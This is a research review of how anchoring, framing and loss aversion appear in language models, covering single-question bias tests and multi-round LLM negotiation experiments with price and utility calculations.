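# Anchoring, framing and loss aversion in language-model agents during multi-step economic tasks

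## Anchoring, framing and loss aversion, and how a longer task could change them

Psychologists and economists have studied anchoring, framing effects and loss aversion in people since the 1970s as departures from consistent choice. Anchoring occurs when a number or item seen early shifts a later judgement more than the information it carries justifies. A framing effect occurs when a choice changes because the same outcomes are described differently, for example as gains or as losses. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

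Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often show similar shifts in single-question tests, in which a researcher asks one self-contained question and records the answer, and nothing follows from it. But companies and researchers increasingly run the same models as agents, which take a series of actions, such as making offers, placing orders or calling a piece of software, and receive the results before acting again. An agent may haggle over a price for a dozen rounds or restock a shop for a simulated year. Whether a bias found in one answer persists through such a process has to be tested, and there are decent arguments on both sides.

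### Three experiments and two formulas

In the standard demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had received 10 and 45 among those who had received 65.

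The anchoring index turns this into a single figure, the shift in estimates divided by the distance between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect on the estimates, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors were. The measure goes back to *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). Jacowitz and Kahneman first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The anchors are therefore high or low relative to what people already believe, so results from different questions can be compared on one scale. For people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026).

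The wheel's number is random and unrelated to the United Nations, so any pull it has on an estimate is an error. But a seller's asking price usually carries some information about what the seller knows or will accept, so a sensible buyer should move towards it a little. In bargaining experiments, the hard part is working out how much movement would have been reasonable.

The classic example of framing is a choice between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told one group of 152 respondents that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, the sure option. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme,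 while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same, but only 22% of this group took the sure option. The framing effect is the difference between the two groups, 50 percentage points.

Loss aversion shows up in bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students how large a gain would make them accept an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202. From these and other choices they estimated the value function of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Its input x is a gain or loss counted from a reference point, the level (such as a purchase price) from which outcomes count as gains or losses:

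v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Winning $100 has a value of about 57.5 on this scale, and losing $100 has a value of about −129.5. A bet with equal chances of each has an average value of −36, so the function predicts a refusal. The exponent below 1 makes each further dollar count for less, and the 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient.

The exponent also explains part of the disease result. If we apply the function to lives instead of dollars and leave out the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is worth about 88% as much as surely saving 200, so the sure option wins. When the same options are described as deaths, a two-in-three chance of losing 600 people is about 95% as bad as surely losing 400, so the gamble wins. Moving the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies" is enough to reverse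 the choice.

The coefficient should be treated with some caution because it depends on the equation a researcher fits and on whose choices are included. With 2.25 and 0.88 in the formula and equal weight on the two halves of the bet, it takes a gain of about $251 to balance a $100 loss, well above the $202 that the median student asked for. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955. *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) reports lower values from two earlier meta-analyses, 1.31 for financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for brand choice. A model with a coefficient of 1.4 could therefore look typical or less loss-averse than usual, depending on the benchmark.

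### What an agent has that a single question lacks

A language model produces each output from its context, which is all the text it reads before that output, including its own earlier replies. If it offers $400 in round one, its context in round two includes that offer and the other side's answer. The first number becomes part of the input whether it came from the user or from the model itself.

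People also anchor on their own unfinished work. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, one group of students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group saw the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, while the true answer is 40,320. The students had multiplied the first few terms and stayed too close to the result. An agent that makes a rough valuation at the start and refines it later runs a similar risk.

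An agent also gets feedback, such as a rejected offer, a stock-out or a lost auction. It may face counterparties who respond to its actions and may have reasons to exploit it. It can often call tools, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a program it writes itself. Consequences also carry forward, since money spent in step three is unavailable in step four and a supplier who has walked away does not come back.

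Splitting a decision into steps can act as a frame. In one of the 1981 problems, respondents had a 75% chance of leaving a game with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before knowing whether they would reach it, they chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 at that stage, and 74% chose the sure $30. Another group saw the same prospects with the two stages combined into one, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Since the payoffs and overall probabilities were identical, the staging accounts for the difference. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people evaluated the second stage as if they had already reached it, so that a 25% chance of $30 felt like a certain $30.

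Another of their problems is closer to the situation of an agent that makes decisions one at a time. Respondents made two choices side by side. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. In all, 73% made both of these choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When a new group of 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them picked the better pair. An agent that handles each order or trade as a separate problem could make the same mistake, and could avoid it by adding up its position first.

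These features also increase the number of ways to run an experiment. Vaccaro lists memory settings, tool choice, number of turns and output length among the design decisions that can change a result, and often there is no principled default. For example, whether an anchor lasts could depend on whether the agent keeps its full history or starts each round with a cleared context.

### Persist, amplify, wash out

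Whether a bias persists, amplifies or washes out depends on how its measured effect in a longer task compares with its effect in a single question. Both measurements must use the same model, anchor or wording, quantity to judge, and scale. Suppose a model's anchoring index is 0.36 when it values a used car in one reply. If the prices it pays after ten rounds of bargaining still differ by about 0.36 of the gap between the anchors, the bias has persisted. If they differ by 0.60 of the gap, the bias has amplified, and if they differ by 0.05, it has nearly washed out.

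Most of the difficulty lies in matching the long task to a single-question counterpart. Without that counterpart, an experiment can show that an anchor still matters at the end of the long task, but not whether its effect has persisted or decayed. If the sample is small, a result that misses statistical significance is only weak evidence that the bias has washed out. For example, an index of 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.4 is compatible with all three outcomes. The conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure the bias. An agent that over-orders by 5% every week for a year accumulates a large bill, but its bias has persisted at 5%.

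There are good reasons to expect these effects to fade over a longer task. New evidence reduces the influence of an early number. Feedback can expose errors that a single question would not, and in a competitive market a bidder who overpays runs out of money and a seller who asks too much makes no sales. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, may also do the addition that respondents in the two-choice problem failed to do, and an agent with a spreadsheet can do it mechanically.

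Anchoring could grow stronger over a longer task because the agent keeps rereading its own record. Each time it rereads "my offer is $400", it also sees the figure as a commitment, and a consistent next move is one close to $400. Early choices also affect what the agent sees later. For example, a search for hotels under $100 returns only those hotels, and a high opening bid draws a high reply.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last point. Two agents estimate the value of an object worth 100, one starting from an anchor of 60 and the other from 140. At each step, both receive a new signal and move their estimates 30% of the way towards it. If every signal reads 100, the anchor's weight in the estimate falls to 70% after one step, 49% after two, and about 17% (0.7^5) after five. The estimates are then 93.3 and 106.7, and the original gap of 80 has shrunk to about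 13.

Suppose the anchor also affects which evidence each agent sees, because each agent sets a price filter around its starting number. The agent with the low anchor sees signals of 80 and the agent with the high anchor sees signals of 120, each halfway between the agent's anchor and the truth. Both agents still move 30% of the way toward the signal each time.

| Signals received | Share of the gap left, independent signals | Share of the gap left, signals filtered by the anchor |
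|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 2 | 49% | 75% |
| 3 | 34% | 67% |
| 5 | 17% | 58% |
| 10 | 3% | 51% |

After five steps the estimates are 76.6 and 123.4. They are converging on 80 and 120, so more steps of the same kind never bring the gap below 40, half its original size. The agents still update as before, but on skewed samples. This filtering preserves some of the anchor's effect without increasing it. The gap would grow past its original 80 only if the signals were further apart than the anchors, which might happen if a counterparty answered each high bid with an even higher demand.

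The 30% and the filter are both assumptions. If independent signals removed 3% of the remaining anchor each round, 86% of it would be left after five rounds.

### Stakes, expertise and experience in people

The same dispute about people is much older. Economists long suspected that biases appeared in laboratory experiments because too little money was at stake. *Judgment under Uncertainty* had already reported that payoffs for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, but the payoffs in such experiments were small. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) studied 1,236 students in Nairobi, offering some a bonus of about $130 for a correct answer, more than the median participant's monthly income, and others about $1.30. For the anchoring questions, a digit of each student's phone number determined whether the anchor was around 20 or around 80. Students offered the high bonus spent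 24% longer on these questions. At the standard bonus, estimates rose by 0.49 for each point of the anchor (with anchors at two levels, that slope is close to an anchoring index). The high bonus changed the slope by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.08, which is consistent with a small reduction in anchoring but not with its near elimination. The high bonus clearly helped on only one task, a pair of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Enke and colleagues conclude that extra effort does little when people lack the right way of looking at a problem.

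Studies of whether expertise reduces these biases have had mixed results. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and gave them information packets that differed only in the listing price. Both groups' valuations followed the listing price, though the agents tended to deny having used it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half should accept. Ordinary visitors swapped far less often, a pattern known as the endowment effect and usually attributed to loss aversion, while dealers and the most active collectors swapped close to half the time. The difference may be that card traders get quick, personal feedback on hundreds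 of deals, whereas estate agents seldom learn what a house would have fetched at another listing price. This is a guess, because the two studies measured different biases, but it suggests asking what kind of feedback a language-model agent gets before assuming that more rounds will help.

Framing pay as something workers could lose has had mixed results over time in real jobs. The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion* describes a factory where presenting a bonus this way raised team productivity by about 1% beyond the effect of the bonus itself, and the effect did not fade during the study. In schools, paying teachers in advance with the threat of taking the money back helped one year but not the next.

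### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

None of this transfers directly to a model, because "high stakes" is ambiguous there. The students in Nairobi could spend their bonus money. Typing "you have $10,000" into a prompt may change a model's output, but the model does not gain or lose $10,000. Vaccaro included an "incentivized" system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a task) as one of three variants in an anchoring demonstration, but this tests the effect of wording rather than real stakes.

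*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) shows how easily stated wealth gets mixed up with other instructions. The experiment had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, play a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds. As a "rich" persona with $10,000 it played 1.1 rounds on average, and as a "poor" persona with $50 it played 37.4. Dubedy explains this difference with prospect theory. But the rich persona was also instructed to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", and the poor one to take calculated risks to improve its situation. A model that simply followed these instructions would have produced much the same gap. A cleaner test would hold the goal fixed and vary only the balance, or multiply every sum by 100 as the Nairobi experiment did. The value function predicts that such scaling should leave choices between bets unchanged, because it multiplies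 the values of all outcomes by the same factor.

The slot machine task also gives preliminary evidence of how the model responds to feedback over many rounds. The poor persona's risk ratings barely changed (their rank correlation with the round number was 0.03), but steady ratings aren't an error in themselves when a machine's odds are fixed. The model's fairness scores are more informative. Out of 100, they averaged 60 for a machine that paid out half the time and 54 for one that paid out 35% of the time, so the feedback had some effect, but a small one.

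Stakes can be more than a line in a prompt. Within a run, the game can end when the balance reaches zero, so early losses remove later options however the model interprets the word "dollar". During training, developers can reward profitable behaviour and so change the model itself, which is probably the closest equivalent to List's card traders learning from their deals. When an agent spends a customer's money, the loss is real, but the customer bears it. Students put in more effort for a large bonus, and a developer can vary a model's effort in a similar way, without mentioning money, by changing how much text it may use to reason.

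## What single-question tests of language models find

Single-question tests cost little, so researchers can run them on a large scale. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 language models to test for eight biases, including anchoring and framing. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 short scenarios, filled in each with 25 different sets of words and numbers, and phrased every version at five levels of detail. The newest models they tested, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in the first half of 2025.

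In one anchoring example, the model reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then estimates how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since the population is over 20 million. In a framing example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because 11% mortality means 89% success.

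The table gives the share of answers that matched the bias for six of the 45 models. Its last column covers choices between a sure gain and a gamble with a possible loss, which are the assessment's closest test of loss aversion.

| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Sure gain or risky gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28% | 6% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 19% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 26% | 26% |
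| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19% | 32% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 74% | 62% |

Size and reasoning helped much more with framing than with anchoring. Model size explained 12% of the variation in framing scores but only 2% in anchoring scores. Being a reasoning model explained about 21% of the variation in framing scores and almost none in anchoring scores. Qwen2.5-14B gave the biased answer to 64% of framing questions, while a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did so for 17%. Their anchoring rates were 30% and 31%. One likely reason is that the surgeon question contains a short calculation (100 − 11 = 89), which models usually do when they write out their reasoning. There is no similar step for calculating how much an irrelevant number has moved an estimate.

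More detailed prompts slightly reduced both anchoring and framing effects. Adding context and a clear restatement of the task cut the average anchoring rate from 39% to 35%, and further detail did not lower it more. The framing rate fell from 53% with the barest prompt to 44% when the prompt also listed the steps to follow.

These percentages are not anchoring indices, because Knipper and colleagues did not compare each answer with one given without the anchor. A model that cannot estimate Florida's population can therefore look anchored. They also counted irrelevant answers as unbiased, which may be why Llama-3.2-1B does about as well on anchoring as a model 70 times its size.

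In the published example of the gambles, a model can take 100 coins for certain or accept an 80% chance of winning 200 with a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure coins counts as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but ordinary caution about risk would also be a reason to take them. Under the value function of prospect theory, with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and probabilities taken at face value, the gamble is worth about 71 and the sure coins about 58, so that degree of loss aversion is not enough to produce the "biased" choice.

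In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on judgement questions that mixed anchoring with other biases, such as sunk costs. They asked each question with and without the element meant to cause the bias. Adding this element moved the average answer by 4.3 points out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so the effect of any one bias may be larger. Prompts that warned against the bias slightly reduced accuracy on these questions.

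### 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment

How much do such results depend on the way a researcher sets up the test? Vaccaro ran an anchoring experiment on nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none), three distances for the anchor, and three ways of delivering it (as a comparison, embedded in the text, or as an incidental mention). There were five estimation questions and two rules for handling outliers, which either kept or excluded them:

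9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

The anchoring index varied by specification, from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchors, to above 1. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

The claim that models are anchored is therefore incomplete without at least the model, the question, the distance of the anchor and the way the prompt introduces it. Some of the spread is probably real, since a model may treat a passing mention differently from a number it has to compare with its answer, and some is probably noise. The outlier rule also doubles the number of specifications without adding any data. The range alone doesn't show how common each result is, so it can't support the claim that models are free of anchoring. Vaccaro takes no position on whether they are and presents the exercise as an illustration.

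Researchers could mislead readers by choosing which of these results to report after seeing them. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and 270 combinations of the other settings, so the grid allows 22,680 possible three-model papers. Some will show consistent anchoring and others none, so a paper that reports "consistent evidence across three models" may be less robust than it sounds.

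Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy. Before collecting data, researchers would publish their hypotheses, the exact model versions and prompts, and the rules for excluding answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried in pilot runs. Releasing the code afterwards is less useful for this purpose, because it lets others reproduce the reported experiment but leaves out the abandoned ones.

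The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search through many settings without disclosing it. That seems right, although a researcher can still run the search first, preregister the setting that worked best and lie about the pilots. Preregistration also can't make one setting representative of the rest. To cover the others, researchers would have to preregister a whole grid of settings and a rule for combining the results, then report all of them.

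### A price recommendation in a single answer

In 2026, Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested a task closer to economic work than trivia questions. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The brief included the unit cost of $12, the target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. Over 1,000 runs with no suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT. In the other runs, one extra sentence attributed a suggested price to one of seven sources, including an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey and another language model.

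Averaged over the sources, a suggestion of $78 raised Claude's price by $6.41, and a suggestion of $52 lowered it by $5.38. The recommendations therefore differed by $11.79 for suggestions $26 apart, which gives an anchoring index of 0.45. The same calculation for the other suggested prices gives very different values:

| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the model's own median | 0.45 | 0.69 |
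| About 55% below and above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Claude's anchoring looks typically human in the first row and almost absent in the last, although the model, product and wording are the same. GPT's index fell from the first row to the second, but its average shift in dollars, which would matter to a company paying the bill, was largest in the second row, at $17.76 after a suggestion of $90.

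Both models gave less weight to implausible prices. A suggestion of $1,000 moved Claude's recommendation by only $0.48 and GPT's by $5.55. Removing the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers from the brief left the overall pattern much the same, but Claude then copied a suggestion of $78 exactly in 27% of answers, up from 15%.

Like a seller's asking price, a consultant's suggestion may carry real information, and Claude responded more to McKinsey than to the intern. Its price moved by $8.46 when McKinsey suggested $78 and by $5.17 when the intern did. GPT raised its price by about $11 for either source when the suggestion was $70, which is harder to justify. When the intern suggested $58, GPT's own median, its average recommendation rose from about $57 to $63, past the suggested price, which anchoring can't explain. Mentioning a suggestion may raise GPT's prices a little, whatever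 the number. The index removes this increase if it is the same for high and low suggestions, but a comparison with the no-suggestion runs does not.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried a third model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They found that its answers were unreliable and showed little or no anchoring to the suggestions, so they dropped it from the rest of the study. They disclose this, but Vaccaro warns about this kind of choice.

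### Position and attention inside the model

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that anchoring is unavoidable in standard language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They process each token using information from earlier tokens, with weights called attention determining how much each earlier token contributes.

In their anchoring theorem, Wu and colleagues conclude from two assumptions that an answer must contain some information about any anchor that came before the question. The first assumption is that attention weights are never negative and that at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one. The second is that no token can attend to a later one. Both hold for the ordinary transformer models behind most chatbots. Models with sparse attention, in which a token can attend to only part of the earlier text, can break the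 first assumption for an anchor outside that part. The theorem does not cover state-space models such as Mamba, which process sequences differently.

Even if that is true, it does not establish anchoring, because a model that always moved away from the anchor would also satisfy the theorem. The proof also has gaps. Its assumptions guarantee a positive attention weight somewhere in the model, but not necessarily between the question and the anchor, and later layers could cancel the anchor's influence before the model answers. The example bound of 3.2 nats (a unit of information) is too high for a typical experiment, where learning which of two equally likely anchors a prompt contained provides only 0.69 nats.

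The assumptions also don't imply the supporting result that earlier positions always receive more total attention. In a text of three tokens, for example, the first can attend only to itself. The second could give 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third could give 10% to the first, 80% to the second and 10% to itself. Both assumptions hold, but the first token receives 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 in total and the second receives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

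Wu and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B, estimation questions with an anchor in one of eight sentences. The anchor's effect declined as it moved from the first sentence towards the last, and an exponential curve explained 89% of the variation. The fitted rate of decline was only 0.0127. If that is the rate per sentence, an anchor in the eighth sentence still had about 91% of the effect of one in the first. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is an open question whether newer ones behave the same way.

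武並, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), intervened directly on a model's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model with 2,560 heads, haggled over a price. The negotiation took several turns, but the study bears on what happens inside the model. The researchers looked for the heads in the buyer whose attention shifted most from the seller's opening price to the buyer's own target price when a prompt warned about anchoring. They then cut the output of the top ten heads to 1% of its normal strength.

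Each deal scored 1 if the buyer got its target price, 0 if it paid the most it was supposed to accept, and below 0 if it paid more. In 130 test negotiations with a seller instructed to use anchoring, suppressing the selected heads improved the average score from −0.55 to −0.42, while suppressing ten random heads left it at −0.56. But suppressing the selected heads also improved the score when the seller had no such instruction, from −0.09 to −0.03. The loss due to the seller's tactic therefore shrank only from 0.46 to 0.39, and chance could easily explain a change of that size given how widely the scores varied. Warning the buyer worked better, with a score of −0.34.

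One set of random heads is also a weak control. Huang and colleagues reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% by shifting two models' internal activations in directions associated with bias. Random directions also reduced it, and the chosen directions did only 1.6% better, so an intervention can weaken a bias without targeting its cause.

### What a conversation changes

Talking before a decision doesn't necessarily make a bias stronger or weaker, at least in people. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 participants chat with a scripted assistant, which then asked them to make a choice. They measured status quo bias, a preference for the current option that may come partly from loss aversion. After a few easy yes-or-no questions, 51% chose a particular split of a road-safety budget when it was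 the current policy, and 14% chose it when a different split was. After a harder chat involving arithmetic and memory, the figures were 47% and 16%. Participants found the harder chat much more demanding, but Pilli and Nallur found no evidence that it changed the bias. A choice between two jobs gave a similar result. The result for an investment choice is difficult to interpret, because the printed counts imply a large bias while the reported statistics imply none.

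Pilli and Nallur then gave agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's demographic details and chat transcript, and asked them to answer as that person. The agents closely reproduced the human biases. But because the agents were asked to imitate people, a biased answer could be the correct one, so the experiment can't show how the same models would choose on a user's behalf.

Suggesting a different price can have a much larger effect after a model has answered than in the original prompt. In another part of the T-shirt experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef let the model recommend a price, then asked whether it was sure and said that someone had suggested a different one. Claude adopted the $78 suggestion exactly in 14.8% of answers when it was in the original prompt and in 97.5% when it came as a challenge. For $160, the rate rose from zero to 12.6% after one challenge and 83.4% after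 as many as five. In one run, Claude first defended a price of $48, then switched to $160 because an intern had suggested it, and rewrote its reasons to place the shirt in the luxury market.

GPT resisted more. It never adopted $160. It adopted exactly $70 in 32% of conversations after one challenge and 68% after up to five, compared with 7% when the suggestion was in the original prompt. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a later suggestion moves both models more. For GPT, that conclusion depends on counting only exact matches. With the suggestion in the original prompt, 85% of its answers were within $2 of $70, while the published counts imply that about 69% of conversations reached that range after the challenges. By this measure, having already named a price made GPT somewhat harder to move.

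Claude's reversals also fit poorly with the idea that the earliest number has the most influence. However, the follow-up changes more than the timing, since it also adds doubt ("Are you sure?") and later rounds are more insistent. A neutral follow-up with the same suggestion would separate the effect of timing from the effect of doubt.

Few methods are better than one-answer tests at attributing a change to a single number or phrase. Cohen and Hage-Youssef kept the brief fixed, added one sentence and ran each version 300 times. But the brief gave the model all the evidence at once, and nobody tried to sell the shirt, so even a price of $160 had no consequences.

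## Negotiation experiments that vary the opening offer

In a negotiation, the other side can counter a high opening price, so the final price shows whether the first number still matters several rounds later. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) gave an early report of anchoring in this setting. Two copies of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 bargained over an object. The seller's production cost was a random number from 20 to 40, and the most the buyer would pay was a random number from 60 to 80. Each side knew only its own figure. Over 100 games, the final price tended to rise with the seller's opening price (a rank correlation of 0.716). Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found the same pattern in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

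These correlations don't establish anchoring, because the sellers chose their own opening offers. A seller with a cost of 40 has reason to open higher than one with a cost of 20, and also to hold out for a higher final price. Opening and final prices would therefore rise together even if the buyer ignored the opening. To measure the opening's effect, a researcher has to vary it and keep everything else the same.

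### 161 listings, with and without a high opening

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model negotiate over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist listings. Each item had a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer, and each negotiation lasted up to 20 turns. The models negotiated over every item twice, with different randomly chosen personalities, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition.

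In the baseline condition, neither side received any instruction about anchoring. In the second condition, the prompt explained the anchoring effect to the seller and told it to open above its target, without naming a figure. In the third, the buyer was also warned that the seller would do this and advised to keep the target in mind, counter with a low offer, and ask the seller to justify the price.

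Takenami and colleagues scored each deal by its utility to the two sides. For a price p:

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − p) / (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

seller's utility = (p − seller's minimum) / (seller's target − seller's minimum)

The buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept rather than walk away. As in the attention-head experiment, a buyer scores 1 at its target, 0 at its reservation price and less than 0 above that. Takenami and colleagues did not give the agents reservation prices but added them afterwards, for scoring only. They divided the gap between the two targets in the ratio 3:4:3, so the seller's minimum is 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, and the buyer's maximum is 70% of the way.

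With this rule the two utilities always add up to 4/7, so the buyer's utility determines the seller's. The percentages in the table are the buyer's utility converted back into a price, where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

| Model | Baseline | Seller opens high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 (73%) | −0.41 (99%) | −0.35 (95%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 (56%) | −0.34 (94%) | −0.21 (85%) |
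| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 (41%) | −0.21 (85%) | −0.02 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 (69%) | −0.39 (97%) | −0.19 (83%) |

All the differences between conditions are statistically significant. GPT-4o sellers that opened high got nearly their full target price on average. Llama 3 buyers lost the most and GPT-4o buyers lost the least, though the GPT-4o buyers had already conceded most of the gap at baseline. All four models date from 2024.

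The measure of susceptibility is the buyer's loss of utility:

Δu = buyer's utility at the baseline price − buyer's utility at the price after a high opening

For GPT-4o this is about 0.37. The figure doesn't account for how far the opening moved, so a seller that added 5% to its opening counts the same as one that added 30%. It is therefore not an anchoring index and can't be compared with the 0.45 that Claude scored when pricing T-shirts. The scale also makes small price differences on cheap items look large. For a stool with targets of $13 and $15, one extra dollar lowers the buyer's utility by 0.71. For an apartment with targets of $1,530 and $2,550, it would take an extra $510 to lower it by the same amount.

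After each negotiation, the agents filled in a 16-question satisfaction survey written for people. GPT-4o buyers rated the process slightly higher after a high opening (5.42 out of 7, against 5.30), even though they had paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer counts a large discount as a success. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because the baseline rating rose to 5.96 when the researchers showed the model the finished dialogues again, and that change is much bigger than the difference between the conditions. The buyers' assigned personalities had no clear relation to their susceptibility to anchoring.

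### Warnings and reasoning models

The warning recovered about a sixth of GPT-4o buyers' losses and about half of Qwen2.5 buyers' losses. Takenami and colleagues then kept the same sellers but replaced the buyers with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B.

| Buyer | Seller | Baseline utility | Loss after a high opening | Loss when also warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
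| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less to a high opening offer than Qwen2.5 did, with or without a warning. But o1 lost less than GPT-4o only when warned. Without the warning, o1 still paid less than GPT-4o, as it had at baseline, but it lost just as much to the high opening. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are generally less prone to anchoring, but without a warning this holds only for QwQ. The QwQ result is more informative than the o1 result because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5.

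QwQ's loss of 0.00 doesn't establish that advice to counter low and ask for reasons eliminated the effect of the high opening, because no condition combined that advice with a normal opening. The advice would help most buyers, even when the seller opened normally. If it would have raised QwQ's utility from 0.29 to 0.50 against a normal opening, then the high opening still reduced QwQ's utility by about 0.20. The attention-head intervention on Qwen2.5 had a similar problem, since it also improved the buyer's deals against sellers who weren't instructed to anchor.

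### One apartment, four negotiations

Takenami and colleagues print four negotiations over the same single-storey apartment, with a seller's target of $2,550 and a buyer's target of $1,530. The gap is $1,020, so the 3:4:3 rule puts the seller's minimum at $1,836 and the buyer's maximum at $2,244. In the baseline run the two sides settled at $2,150, and when the seller opened high they settled at $2,450:

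(2,244 − 2,150) / (2,244 − 1,530) = 94 / 714 ≈ 0.13

(2,244 − 2,450) / (2,244 − 1,530) = −206 / 714 ≈ −0.29

GPT-4o played the seller in all four runs, and also the buyer in the first three.

| | Baseline | Seller opens high | Buyer also warned | o1 as buyer, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller opens | $2,550 | $2,750 | $2,850 | $2,850 |
| Buyer | $1,530 | $1,530 | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller | $2,300 | $2,650 | $2,750 | $2,550 |
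| Buyer | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,800 |
| Seller | $2,150 | $2,450 | $2,550 | $2,250 |
| Buyer | accepts | accepts | $2,100 | $1,850 |
| Seller | | | $2,400 | $2,050 |
| Buyer | | | accepts | $1,950 |
| Deal | $2,150 | $2,450 | $2,400 | $1,950 |
| Buyer's utility | 0.13 | −0.29 | −0.22 | 0.41 |

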